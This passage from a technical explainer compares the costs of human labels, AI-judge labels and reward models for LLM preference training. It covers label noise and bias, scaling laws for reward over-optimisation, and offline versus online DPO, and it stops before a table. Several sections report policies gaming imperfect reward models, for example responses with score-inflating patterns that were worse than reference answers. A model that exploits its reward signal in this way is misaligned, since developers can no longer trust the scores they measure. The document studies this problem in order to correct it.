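The real bill can be several times higher. Providers charge for a model's reasoning as output, so 2,000 reasoning tokens per call would raise the Sonnet 5.5 figure from $147 to $567. Longer prompts also add to the bill. Liu and colleagues put up to eight labelled example pairs into each judge prompt, which would bring the cost to about $750 at the lengths above. If the judge gives different verdicts in the two orders on 20% of pairs and the developers drop those pairs, each remaining label costs 25% more. The bill can also exceed an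 estimate based on list prices because, as *DuoCook* notes, a routing service may send requests to more expensive providers.

He et al. used nine model calls per pair, with three prompts for each of three models. They used the annotations to set a separate β for each DPO pair rather than to replace the labels, but developers still pay once per dataset and can reuse the annotations in every later run.

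### A reward model costs more to build than to use

Scoring both responses in 10,000 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 0.7 A100-hours on the previous section's assumptions. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* uses Amazon's price of $32.77 an hour for eight A100s, or $4.10 per GPU-hour. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) uses $1.29 per GPU-hour. At these rates the 10,000 labels cost between $0.90 and $2.90, less than they would cost from any judge in the table. Both prices date from 2024, so a current quote would give a better estimate for planning.

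Most of the expense comes from training the reward model, before it scores any responses. The 20,000 human labels cost $10,000 at $0.50 each, and the computing costs about $18 at the higher GPU price. If the model then scores only the 160,000 responses in the earlier GRPO example, training it adds six cents to the cost of each score. That would fall to a tenth of a cent over the 9.2 million responses in one pass of DeepSeekMath's training.

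The same contrast appears with images. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) puts the cost of labelling a set of 232,000 images at under $20 with five existing reward models and over $450 with GPT-4o. At $0.05 per comparison, human labels for a different set would cost $47,950. The lowest figure excludes the cost of building the reward models, which others had already paid.

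A reward model repeats the errors in its training labels every time it scores a response. Developers may also need to buy new labels as the policy changes over a long project.

### The break-even rule

Extra computing to save labels pays when

$$\text{labels saved} \times \text{price per label} > \text{added GPU-hours} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

In the first section's hypothetical example, team A needs 30,000 fewer labels than team B to reach a 60% win rate, but it needs 350 more GPU-hours, which cost $1,435 at $4.10 an hour.

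At $0.50 per human label, the price Liu and colleagues assume for budgeting, the saved labels are worth $15,000 and A's method is much cheaper. With Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, they are worth only $441 and B's method is cheaper. The two methods cost the same at a label price of $1,435/30,000, or about $0.048.

| Source of labels | Value of 30,000 labels | Cheaper at $4.10 per GPU-hour | Cheaper at $1.29 per GPU-hour |
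|---|---|---|---|
| People, $0.50 each | $15,000 | A | A |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $882 | B | A |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $441 | B | B, by about $10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $30 | B | B |

Developers can reuse a fixed set of labels while they tune a method, but they pay for computing in every run. If each team needs ten runs, A's method uses 3,500 more GPU-hours, which cost $14,350 at the higher price and nearly cancel the $15,000 saving on human labels.

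The rule assumes that each team needs the same number of labels no matter who supplies them. If the cheaper labels contain more errors, team B may need more than its original 40,000. Biased labels may keep both teams from reaching 60% as judged by humans.

### Errors that more labels can fix, and errors they cannot

Random errors make labels less informative. If a labeller picks the wrong response in a random fraction ε of pairs, the measured difference between two kinds of response shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Measuring a small difference as precisely as before takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 4 times as many at 25%.

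Liu and colleagues had several kinds of annotator relabel pairs from their human-verified "gold" set. The last column below applies the formula to the annotators' agreement rates, treating every disagreement as a random error.

| Annotator | Agreement on objective / subjective pairs | Labels needed per error-free label |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% / 63% | 4.0 / 14.8 |
| People without language-model tools | 81% / 76% | 2.6 / 3.7 |
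| Language models shown similar human-labelled pairs | 93% / 84% | 1.4 / 2.2 |

By this calculation, the AI judge is still cheaper. Even on subjective pairs, a $0.015 AI label would cost the equivalent of $0.22, compared with $1.85 for a $0.50 human label. The comparison is not entirely fair to people, because the gold labels came from annotators who could use search engines and language models. The 93% figure may also be too high, because the examples in the prompt came from the same gold set.

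An AI judge's errors are often systematic, however, and collecting more of its labels does not reduce them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer a response and the probability that the AI judge does. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers in 45% of pairs and the judge prefers it in 55%. With 10,000 AI labels, the random error is about half a percentage point, but the estimate is still 10 points too high. Training on more of these labels only makes the model match the judge's preferences more closely. Measuring the bias requires some human labels on the same kind of pair.

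*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that AI preferences have low noise and high bias. AI judges may favour long answers or text from their own model family. These biases also distort results when the same judge later evaluates the model. Liu and colleagues found strong biases that differed between language models, so they randomised the order of responses and combined verdicts from several models.

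*HRLAIF* (2024) found that basic AI labelling was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Using a multi-stage procedure for mathematics and multiple-choice questions raised overall accuracy by 9.75%, while the cost per prompt with nine responses rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

People also disagree with one another. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, human annotators matched existing human labels on 70% of pairs about helpfulness, and ChatGPT matched people on 72%. For summaries, the figures were 69% and 63%. So ChatGPT agreed with people about as often as another person did on helpfulness, but less often on summaries.

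Paying several people to label each pair reduces random errors. If each labeller is right 84% of the time, as the InstructGPT agreement rate suggests, a majority of three is right about 93% of the time. By the formula above, this cuts the number of pairs needed by a little under 40% but triples the price per pair. Labelling more pairs once each is therefore better value for training, as long as extra pairs are cheap. Three labels per pair make more sense for a small test set.

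Annotators can disagree without making an error. Liu and colleagues found pairs in which both responses asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording. They discarded pairs when an annotator could not choose between the responses. In early experiments, which they describe as under-studied, mixing opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant cues such as text format.

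### AI feedback in place of human feedback

Liu and colleagues tested how much human and AI checking of training data improves a reward model. They started from a model trained on a filtered seed set and added public preference pairs, either unfiltered or after an AI or human check. Filtering by language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say could be chance. Human checking raised the score to 2.3 points above the seed model's. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI labelling without them.

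A second experiment had the same human annotators work under three conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. With AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs, it reached 72.1. With the full procedure, which added search engines and language models for checking facts and code, it reached 74.2. The three conditions used different subsets of the data, and reward models trained on those subsets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels is hard to tell from no gain. A low price per human label may mean that the annotators did not check the facts.

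In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with either the original human labels or labels from GPT-4o. The pairs came from HH-RLHF and from TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO. On HH-RLHF, the trained model's win rate was 51.0% with human labels and 49.2% with GPT-4o labels. On TL;DR, it was 59.4% with human labels and 59.2% with GPT-4o labels. With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of prompts alone, so neither difference is convincing.

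This does not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, because an AI judge can match quick human labels and still fall short of careful ones. The annotators for Liu and colleagues followed a strict procedure, while Xu and colleagues regard the original labels in both public datasets as noisy.

### Sending only some pairs to people

An early approach was to buy human labels for a small random share of the examples and use a reward model to label the rest. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* reports that this approach, with 15% human labels, achieved performance comparable to full human labelling and cost about $0.10 per example instead of $0.67. Nearly all of the $0.10 pays for the human labels.

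Xu and colleagues choose more deliberately which pairs people label. GPT-4o first labels every pair in a random quarter of the dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o preferred minus its score for the other response. It keeps GPT-4o's label when this difference is large and positive, and reverses the label when the difference is strongly negative. People label pairs from the uncertain range in between, starting near the negative end. The next reward model trains on the high-confidence AI labels and four copies of each human label. After about six rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

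People supplied labels for 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR. The win rates after DPO were:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with people labelling a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In a test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, reward-model accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. It reached only 75.7% without human labels. With human labels but without the extra copies and the removal of doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8%, so choosing the pairs was not enough by itself.

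The saving is large when people do the labelling. At $0.50 each, labelling all 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF would cost $80,500, while labelling six percent would cost $4,800. Using Sonnet 5.5 to judge a quarter of the data would add about $590. On the previous section's assumptions, training and querying the reward models would take roughly 110 A100-hours, or $450, bringing the total to about $5,900. Each round also has to wait for people to label its batch, and Xu and colleagues recommend only a few large batches because smaller ones showed no clear benefit.

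Their experiment probably overstates how well this works with new annotators. No one labelled anything for the study, and the "human" labels came from the datasets. The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. This raised the win rate with human labels on HH-RLHF from 51.0% to 55.7%, so many of the changes were probably right. But the corrected labels were more consistent, and easier for another reward model to predict, than fresh human labels would be. The correction also required the full set of human labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

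Liu and colleagues divide the work between people, judges and reward models on a much larger scale. People label a gold set, and language models label more pairs with gold examples in the prompt. Reward models trained on these labels then check millions of existing public pairs, and language models decide many of the cases where a reward model disagrees with the original label. The budget is the sum of three products:

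$$B \approx c_H n_H + c_J n_J + c_R n_R$$

Here n is the number of pairs and c is the cost per pair for people (H), judges (J) and the large-scale check (R). Liu and colleagues assume costs of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01, respectively. In their example with a $50,000 budget, they spend $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and propose using the rest for 500,000 judge labels and several million checked pairs. The judge labels alone would use up the remaining $25,000, and three million checks would bring the total to $80,000. A $50,000 budget could instead cover, for example, 50,000 human labels, 200,000 judge labels and 1.5 million checked pairs.

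## How much quality additional pairs can buy

To decide how many labels to buy, a planner needs to know their price and have an estimate of how much additional labels would improve the model. Early measurements addressed the related question of how far developers can optimise a policy against an imperfect reward model before true quality starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this with simulated labels because human ones would have cost too much. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined true quality and labelled 100,000 pairs. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised responses against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

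They used PPO and best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes N responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Selecting responses still changes the distribution of outputs, and a standard formula gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

$$K = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

K is 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. With d = √K, the gain in gold reward followed

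$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model. At first the gain rises roughly in proportion to √K. Then the β term catches up, over-optimisation sets in and the gold reward falls. The best-of-N formula came from data up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

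With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-10 gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400. At N = 60,000 it has fallen to 1.16, while using 6,000 times as much computing as best-of-10.

One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, the winner was a muddled answer about a tornado. Its proxy score was higher (0.90, up from 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. By N = 30,000, the gold score on this question had recovered to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

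Random error in the reward model cannot by itself explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed, and the error has half the variance of true quality. Then two-thirds of any rise in the proxy score is real, so true quality keeps rising. True quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep favouring length when the answers are already too long.

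PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a limit on K found with one method does not apply to the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not raise the gold score at any given K. Its effect was like stopping the run earlier, although Gao and colleagues suspect this result depends on the settings. The reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

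### More labels for the reward model

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. More labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but α and β did not change as regularly with dataset size as they had with reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly learned anything. The average loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

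Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the loss at 0.684 and did not change the gold score. More passes therefore cannot make up for a shortage of labels, at least for reward models like these.

Human labels gave a simpler pattern in one case. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted the accuracy of reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons as

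$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the labels adds about one percentage point, roughly twice as much as doubling the model. The same researchers could not find a simple formula for a dataset of summaries, where accuracy jumped somewhere between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

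Developers can also collect new labels during a run. Gao and colleagues estimated, but did not test, the effect of splitting a run into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh labels for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in the rounds add up to d, the final reward is βd ln k higher than with one round. Going from one round to four would add 1.39βd, and going from four to sixteen would add the same again.

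### More computing on the same labels

Developers pay only for computing when they add prompts to a reinforcement learning run or sample more responses to each prompt. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to see how much this helps. Their policies had 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters. They drew prompts from a pool of more than 200,000 and sampled 1 to 16 responses to each one.

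The table gives the average score of the 9-billion-parameter policy on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. This average was 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

| Method and reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, 9 billion parameters | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| PPO, 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |
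| GRPO, 32 billion parameters | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Sampling 16 responses takes four times as much computing as sampling 4, and it added between 0.1 and 1.1 points. Using a larger reward model gave more improvement for the extra computing. By the FLOP count for PPO given earlier, replacing the 9-billion-parameter reward model with the 32-billion one raises the computing per response by only about a quarter, if the value model stays the same size. With 4 responses, that change added 1.2 points. This comparison leaves out the computing needed to train the larger reward model. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, however, the smaller reward model did better, and scores dropped markedly with 16 responses.

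More prompts helped even less. Test scores rose quickly early in training and then almost stopped rising, while the reward kept climbing. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests was 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had seen the same tendency, though with only two policy sizes.

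Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same limit at a larger scale at ByteDance. They added 5 million prompts to an existing 1 million and saw no improvement. Scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's response above a reference answer that was supposed to be hard to beat. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. Training on only the tenth of prompts with the lowest scores, starting with coding and mathematics, beat training on the original prompts by 1.1 points on one of their test sets.

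In both studies, computing increased but the quality of the reward model, which was set by its labels, did not. That would explain the plateaus, and the inflated scores at ByteDance are direct evidence for this explanation. Hou and colleagues are less sure of the cause and also consider weaknesses in the policy training.

### A law for labels and divergence together

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing law for data size in September 2026. They bound the gain in true reward over the starting policy by

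$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence allowed. σ is the spread of true quality among responses. p is the share of all possible responses that would be suitable for a given prompt, and it represents how well labels on some prompts help with others. The smaller of K and log(pM) limits the quality gain, so raising the larger one has no effect.

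The theory treats alignment as picking the best of many candidates whose quality is normally distributed. The best of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, the best of 100 averages 2.51 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. For n draws, this average never exceeds √(2 ln n), and both halves of the proof use this slow growth.

For the half about labels, suppose the developers make M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different responses. They know nothing about the remaining responses, so picking one of those is no better on average than sampling from the starting policy. At most, they can learn which of the 2M responses is best. Only about a fraction p of the 2M suit the prompt, so the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This bound applies to any way of using the labels, including methods with no reward model, because it holds even if the developers learn the exact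 quality of every compared response.

The other half concerns the budget K. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its average gain is zero, and very good responses are exponentially rare in its output. To produce them often, a new policy has to move probability onto rare events, and KL divergence measures the price of doing so. A general inequality from information theory turns this into a limit. For any positive number t,

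$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The first term accounts for how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the second comes from the spread of the normal distribution. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This gives the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues measured.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the limit by taking √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses completely, and the policy can then pick the best suitable one. The gain from this construction depends on log(p√M), while the upper bound depends on log(pM). Because √M has half the logarithm of M, the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels lower the constant but don't change the form of the law, because each response is compared many times and the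 errors average out in its share of wins.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, but with much larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in total. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs.

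They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, about a million in all. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tested tilting in place of best-of-N. Tilting gives more weight to responses with higher proxy scores, in the proportions that ideal KL-penalised reinforcement learning would produce.

For each setting, the study fitted four curves to the results at ten training-set sizes. The table shows R², the share of the variation each curve explains, for some of the settings.

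| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it barely distinguishes the new law from a plain logarithm. For the smallest proxy, the statistical test found no difference between the two, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted slightly better. With clean labels, the tests favoured the new law for both larger proxies. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this exact curve.

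In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones. If these errors were random, making up for them would take about nine times as many labels, by the formula in the previous section. The true number is probably smaller, because the errors fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label matters little.

The smallest training sets may make the curve look steeper at the start than it would be in practice. The researchers added data in whole prompts, so 600 comparisons cover only two prompts, and the reward model processed them in a single update. Part of the early improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts and more updates rather than more labels. An effect of prompt variety is plausible given results from Hou and colleagues, who trained reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions. For the same number of solutions,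 the models did better when the solutions were spread over more questions. A planner who buys one pair per prompt might therefore see better results from the first few hundred labels than this experiment suggests.

### What the next labels buy

The square root of ln M is 2.53 at 600 comparisons and 3.55 at 300,000. On the fitted curves, equal steps in √ln M correspond to equal gains in reward, but the curves also contain a constant, so the ratio of these two numbers isn't how many times larger the gain became. Going from 600 to 1,200 comparisons raises √ln M by 0.134. The table shows how many more labels the same step takes from other starting points and what they cost at the prices used earlier, $0.50 for a human label and $0.015 for one from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

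| Labels so far | √ln M | Further labels for the same gain | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.53 | 600 | $300 | $9 |
| 3,000 | 2.83 | 3,500 | $1,750 | $53 |
| 30,000 | 3.21 | 42,000 | $21,000 | $630 |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 490,000 | $245,000 | $7,350 |

With the plain logarithm, the last step would take 300,000 labels instead of 490,000, still 500 times as many as the first step. Going from 600 to about 10,300 comparisons brings half of the improvement from 600 to 300,000.

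Diminishing returns also make a method that saves labels more valuable late in a project. A method that reaches a given reward with half as many labels saves 600 labels when the alternative needs 1,200, and 150,000 when the alternative needs 300,000. But its gain in reward at a fixed number of labels looks small, because halving the labels from 300,000 to 150,000 loses only about a tenth of the improvement between 600 and 300,000.

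### Matching the computing to the labels

With best-of-N, using a larger KL budget means generating and scoring more responses per prompt. In the earlier example with 8 billion parameters, each response takes 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs to generate and score, so best-of-1,000 takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ per prompt. Increasing N to 8,192 takes about eight times as much computation and raises √K from 2.43 to 2.83, so the limit on the gain rises by only 16%, even with a perfect reward model.

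With an imperfect reward model, extra responses improve quality only as far as the labels support. The theory assumes that the developer makes the best possible use of the labels, so the gain then levels off. In practice, picking the highest-scoring response favors responses that the reward model overrates, so true quality can fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case in which the shortfall from the best policy is at least 0.17ε√N, where ε is the reward model's typical error and N is the number of responses. Quadrupling N doubles this lower bound. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to avoid the decline by choosing more pessimistically among the N responses, which requires neither new labels nor retraining the reward model.

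Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM). Ten times as many labels then justify raising K by 2.3, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many responses per prompt. The rule doesn't give a starting value for K because nobody knows p. Even if p were 1, with 10,000 labels the upper bound would justify an N of about 27,000, while the construction that nearly reaches the bound would stop at about 270. The published fits describe the height of the peak but not the N at which it occurs.

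A planner therefore has to find the peak in quality by testing several values of N, or several checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run, with judgements that do not come from the reward model. Testing five settings on 500 prompts takes 2,500 judgements, which cost $1,250 at $0.50 each. Generating and scoring 1,000 responses to each of the 500 prompts takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, slightly more than the entire GRPO run in the earlier example. Tests of smaller values of N can reuse subsets of the same responses. Starting at low N and stopping once quality no longer rises takes fewer judgements and less computation.

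### How far the law applies

All the labels in the experiment came from the gold model. It gives each response a fixed score, while people disagree, tire and prefer answers that merely look right. The formula fitted to helpfulness labels also shows diminishing returns and is based on human judgements, but it describes a reward model's accuracy, not the quality of a policy after optimisation.

The experiment also didn't include training a policy. Both methods selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, which had also generated the responses in the training pairs. In a PPO or GRPO run, the policy learns to write responses unlike any in the training pairs, and the reward model may fail sooner. The measured peaks could therefore be higher than an actual run would reach with the same labels.

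The theory also assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it does not cover adaptive collection, in which earlier labels guide the choice of later pairs. The assumption that quality is normally distributed seems a less serious limitation, because the law fitted even though the gold scores were skewed towards low values on all four prompts the researchers checked.

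M also counts all comparisons equally, though in real datasets some are more useful than others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites, using readers' votes as labels. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, it scored 84.4 with pairs from StackExchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Liu and colleagues combined nearly all the popular public preference datasets but did not beat their own smaller, curated mixture.

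How much additional pairs help also depends on the kind of quality being measured. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more pairs, the models kept getting better at spotting polished answers that were wrong or off topic. On questions with a correct answer, mainly the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preference showed no trend, partly because the models grew less sensitive to style while some of the tests favoured long, elaborate answers. A team trying to raise its win rate with a judge might therefore add millions of such pairs and see no improvement.

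Such pairs can still reduce the number of labels a team has to buy. Wang and colleagues further trained their forum-trained models on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human-preference samples. Starting from these models helped most when the human-preference samples were scarce, with gains above 10% on some subtasks.

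## Choosing between fixed pairs and freshly sampled responses

Developers who have bought a set of labels can train on the labeled pairs directly with offline DPO. They can also train a reward model on the labels and use it to score new responses for online DPO or for reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO.

### What each method offers

Offline DPO is simple and needs little computing. In the earlier example with 8 billion parameters, GRPO took 24 to 48 times as many GPU-hours. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that one full training run of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 209,000 pairs took roughly 40 GPU-hours on H200s, or about 4 GPU-hours per 20,000 pairs. Because a run takes so little computing, developers can repeat it with different settings. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, the developers tried five learning rates for DPO.

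Online DPO gives the policy feedback on what it currently writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the policy's responses look less and less like the fixed pairs as training goes on. Mistral AI used online DPO for its Ministral 3 models, which sometimes repeated themselves endlessly. Pairs written by other models would rarely show this fault. In the online run, the system automatically marked any looping response as the loser, according to *Ministral 3* (2026).

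Training a reward model lets developers reuse their labels. Once trained on 20,000 labels, the model can score any number of new responses, including responses to prompts that aren't in the labelled data.

It may seem odd that training a reward model and then sampling from the policy helps, since the reward model's information about people's preferences comes only from the labels and its pretraining, and sampling adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested several explanations and found the most support for one that depends on judging a response being easier than writing one. A fairly simple rule might be enough to rank answers about garlic and colds, even though writing a good answer takes more skill. The reward model learns the rule from the labels, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that score well under it.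 If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging a response is as hard as producing it.

A compromise that takes less computing is to keep the fixed responses and change only the labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a preference model on the pairs and then fits the policy to that model's outputs. This can reduce the effect of wrong labels, but it adds no new responses.

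### Coverage

Fixed pairs have good coverage if they contain responses like those the improved policy will give. One common measure is

$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where π* is the improved policy and μ is the distribution that the responses in the pairs came from. A large C means that the improved policy often gives some response that is rare in the data. Suppose it gives a certain kind of answer half the time, while the source of the pairs gives it once in 100,000 responses. C is then at least 50,000, and a set of 10,000 pairs probably contains no such answer.

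A small example shows what offline training can miss. Suppose the starting policy answers the garlic question in only three ways:

| Response | Starting probability | True score |
|---|---|---|
| A: garlic can help, but may make you stink | 49% | 1 |
| B: garlic is one of the best natural antibiotics | 49% | 0 |
| C: the evidence is weak, so rest and drink fluids | 2% | 3 |

With β = 0.5, the policy that maximises score minus KL penalty gives C 66% of the time, A 30% and B 4%. The fixed pairs, however, compare only A with B. The DPO loss on these pairs depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and with plenty of labels it is lowest when A is about 7.4 times as likely as B. The best policy has this ratio, but so does a policy that never gives C (88% A and 12% B), and so does one that gives C 90% of the time and divides the rest between A and B in the same ratio. All three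 policies therefore have the same loss, and this would be true even if C were dangerous advice. How the probability of C changes during training depends on how the network generalises from A and B.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) contains a more extreme case. The reference model never gives the third response, but a policy that gives it 90% of the time can still minimise the DPO loss. PPO rules this policy out because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that sometimes gives a response the reference model never gives.

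In an online run, C appears about 20 times in the first 1,000 responses, and training can then make it more common. This works only if the policy already produces C occasionally and the reward model scores it highly. A reward model trained only on comparisons of A with B may misjudge C because its training data contained nothing like it. Buying labels on the policy's own responses solves this problem directly, while a frozen reward model helps only as far as it generalises.

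*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label responses for a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's own responses fell in a different region from the chosen responses in the fixed pairs. According to the paper, online DPO with such a weak labeller may do poorly unless developers keep updating the labeller as the policy changes.

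### Comparisons from 2024, and what later work changed

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods on the same preference data, capped at 60,908 examples. On average, PPO scored higher than DPO by 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. These gains are modest given how much more computing PPO needs.

A Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), found that online training clearly outperformed offline training in experiments on over-optimisation. Differences in coverage or data quality could not by themselves convincingly explain the gap, so the garlic example explains only part of it. The study also found that policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people prefer, while policies trained online were better at writing responses.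 Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor way to choose between an offline and an online policy.

Comparing PPO with offline DPO changes both the loss and the source of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues tested these separately in 2025. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO, so most of the gap in their tests came from using new responses rather than from the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Periodic DPO came close to fully online training. A team can therefore get much of the benefit of online training without running PPO.

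None of this shows that online training needs fewer labels, since its reward model may supply far more labels than an offline run uses. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared the two at equal label budgets, but for a model that predicts protein structures. It measured quality by TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match. With 100 labels, the difference between online and offline DPO was negligible. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 whether it had 100, 500 or 1,000 labels. The result comes from one protein and five seeds, so it is only weak evidence about language models, but it suggests that online training becomes more data-efficient as the label budget grows.

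### A controlled comparison across model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) compared eight algorithms in a single codebase at four model sizes. Its main task was school mathematics, tested on the 1,319 word problems in GSM8K. These problems have exact numerical answers, and no person judged any of the responses.

All runs started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct models. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at 7,473 training problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers, used the reference solutions instead, so the methods did not all learn from the same information. The online runs used GRPO with four responses per problem and no KL penalty. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated all the weights.

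The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. IPO is a DPO variant with a squared loss, and KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad.

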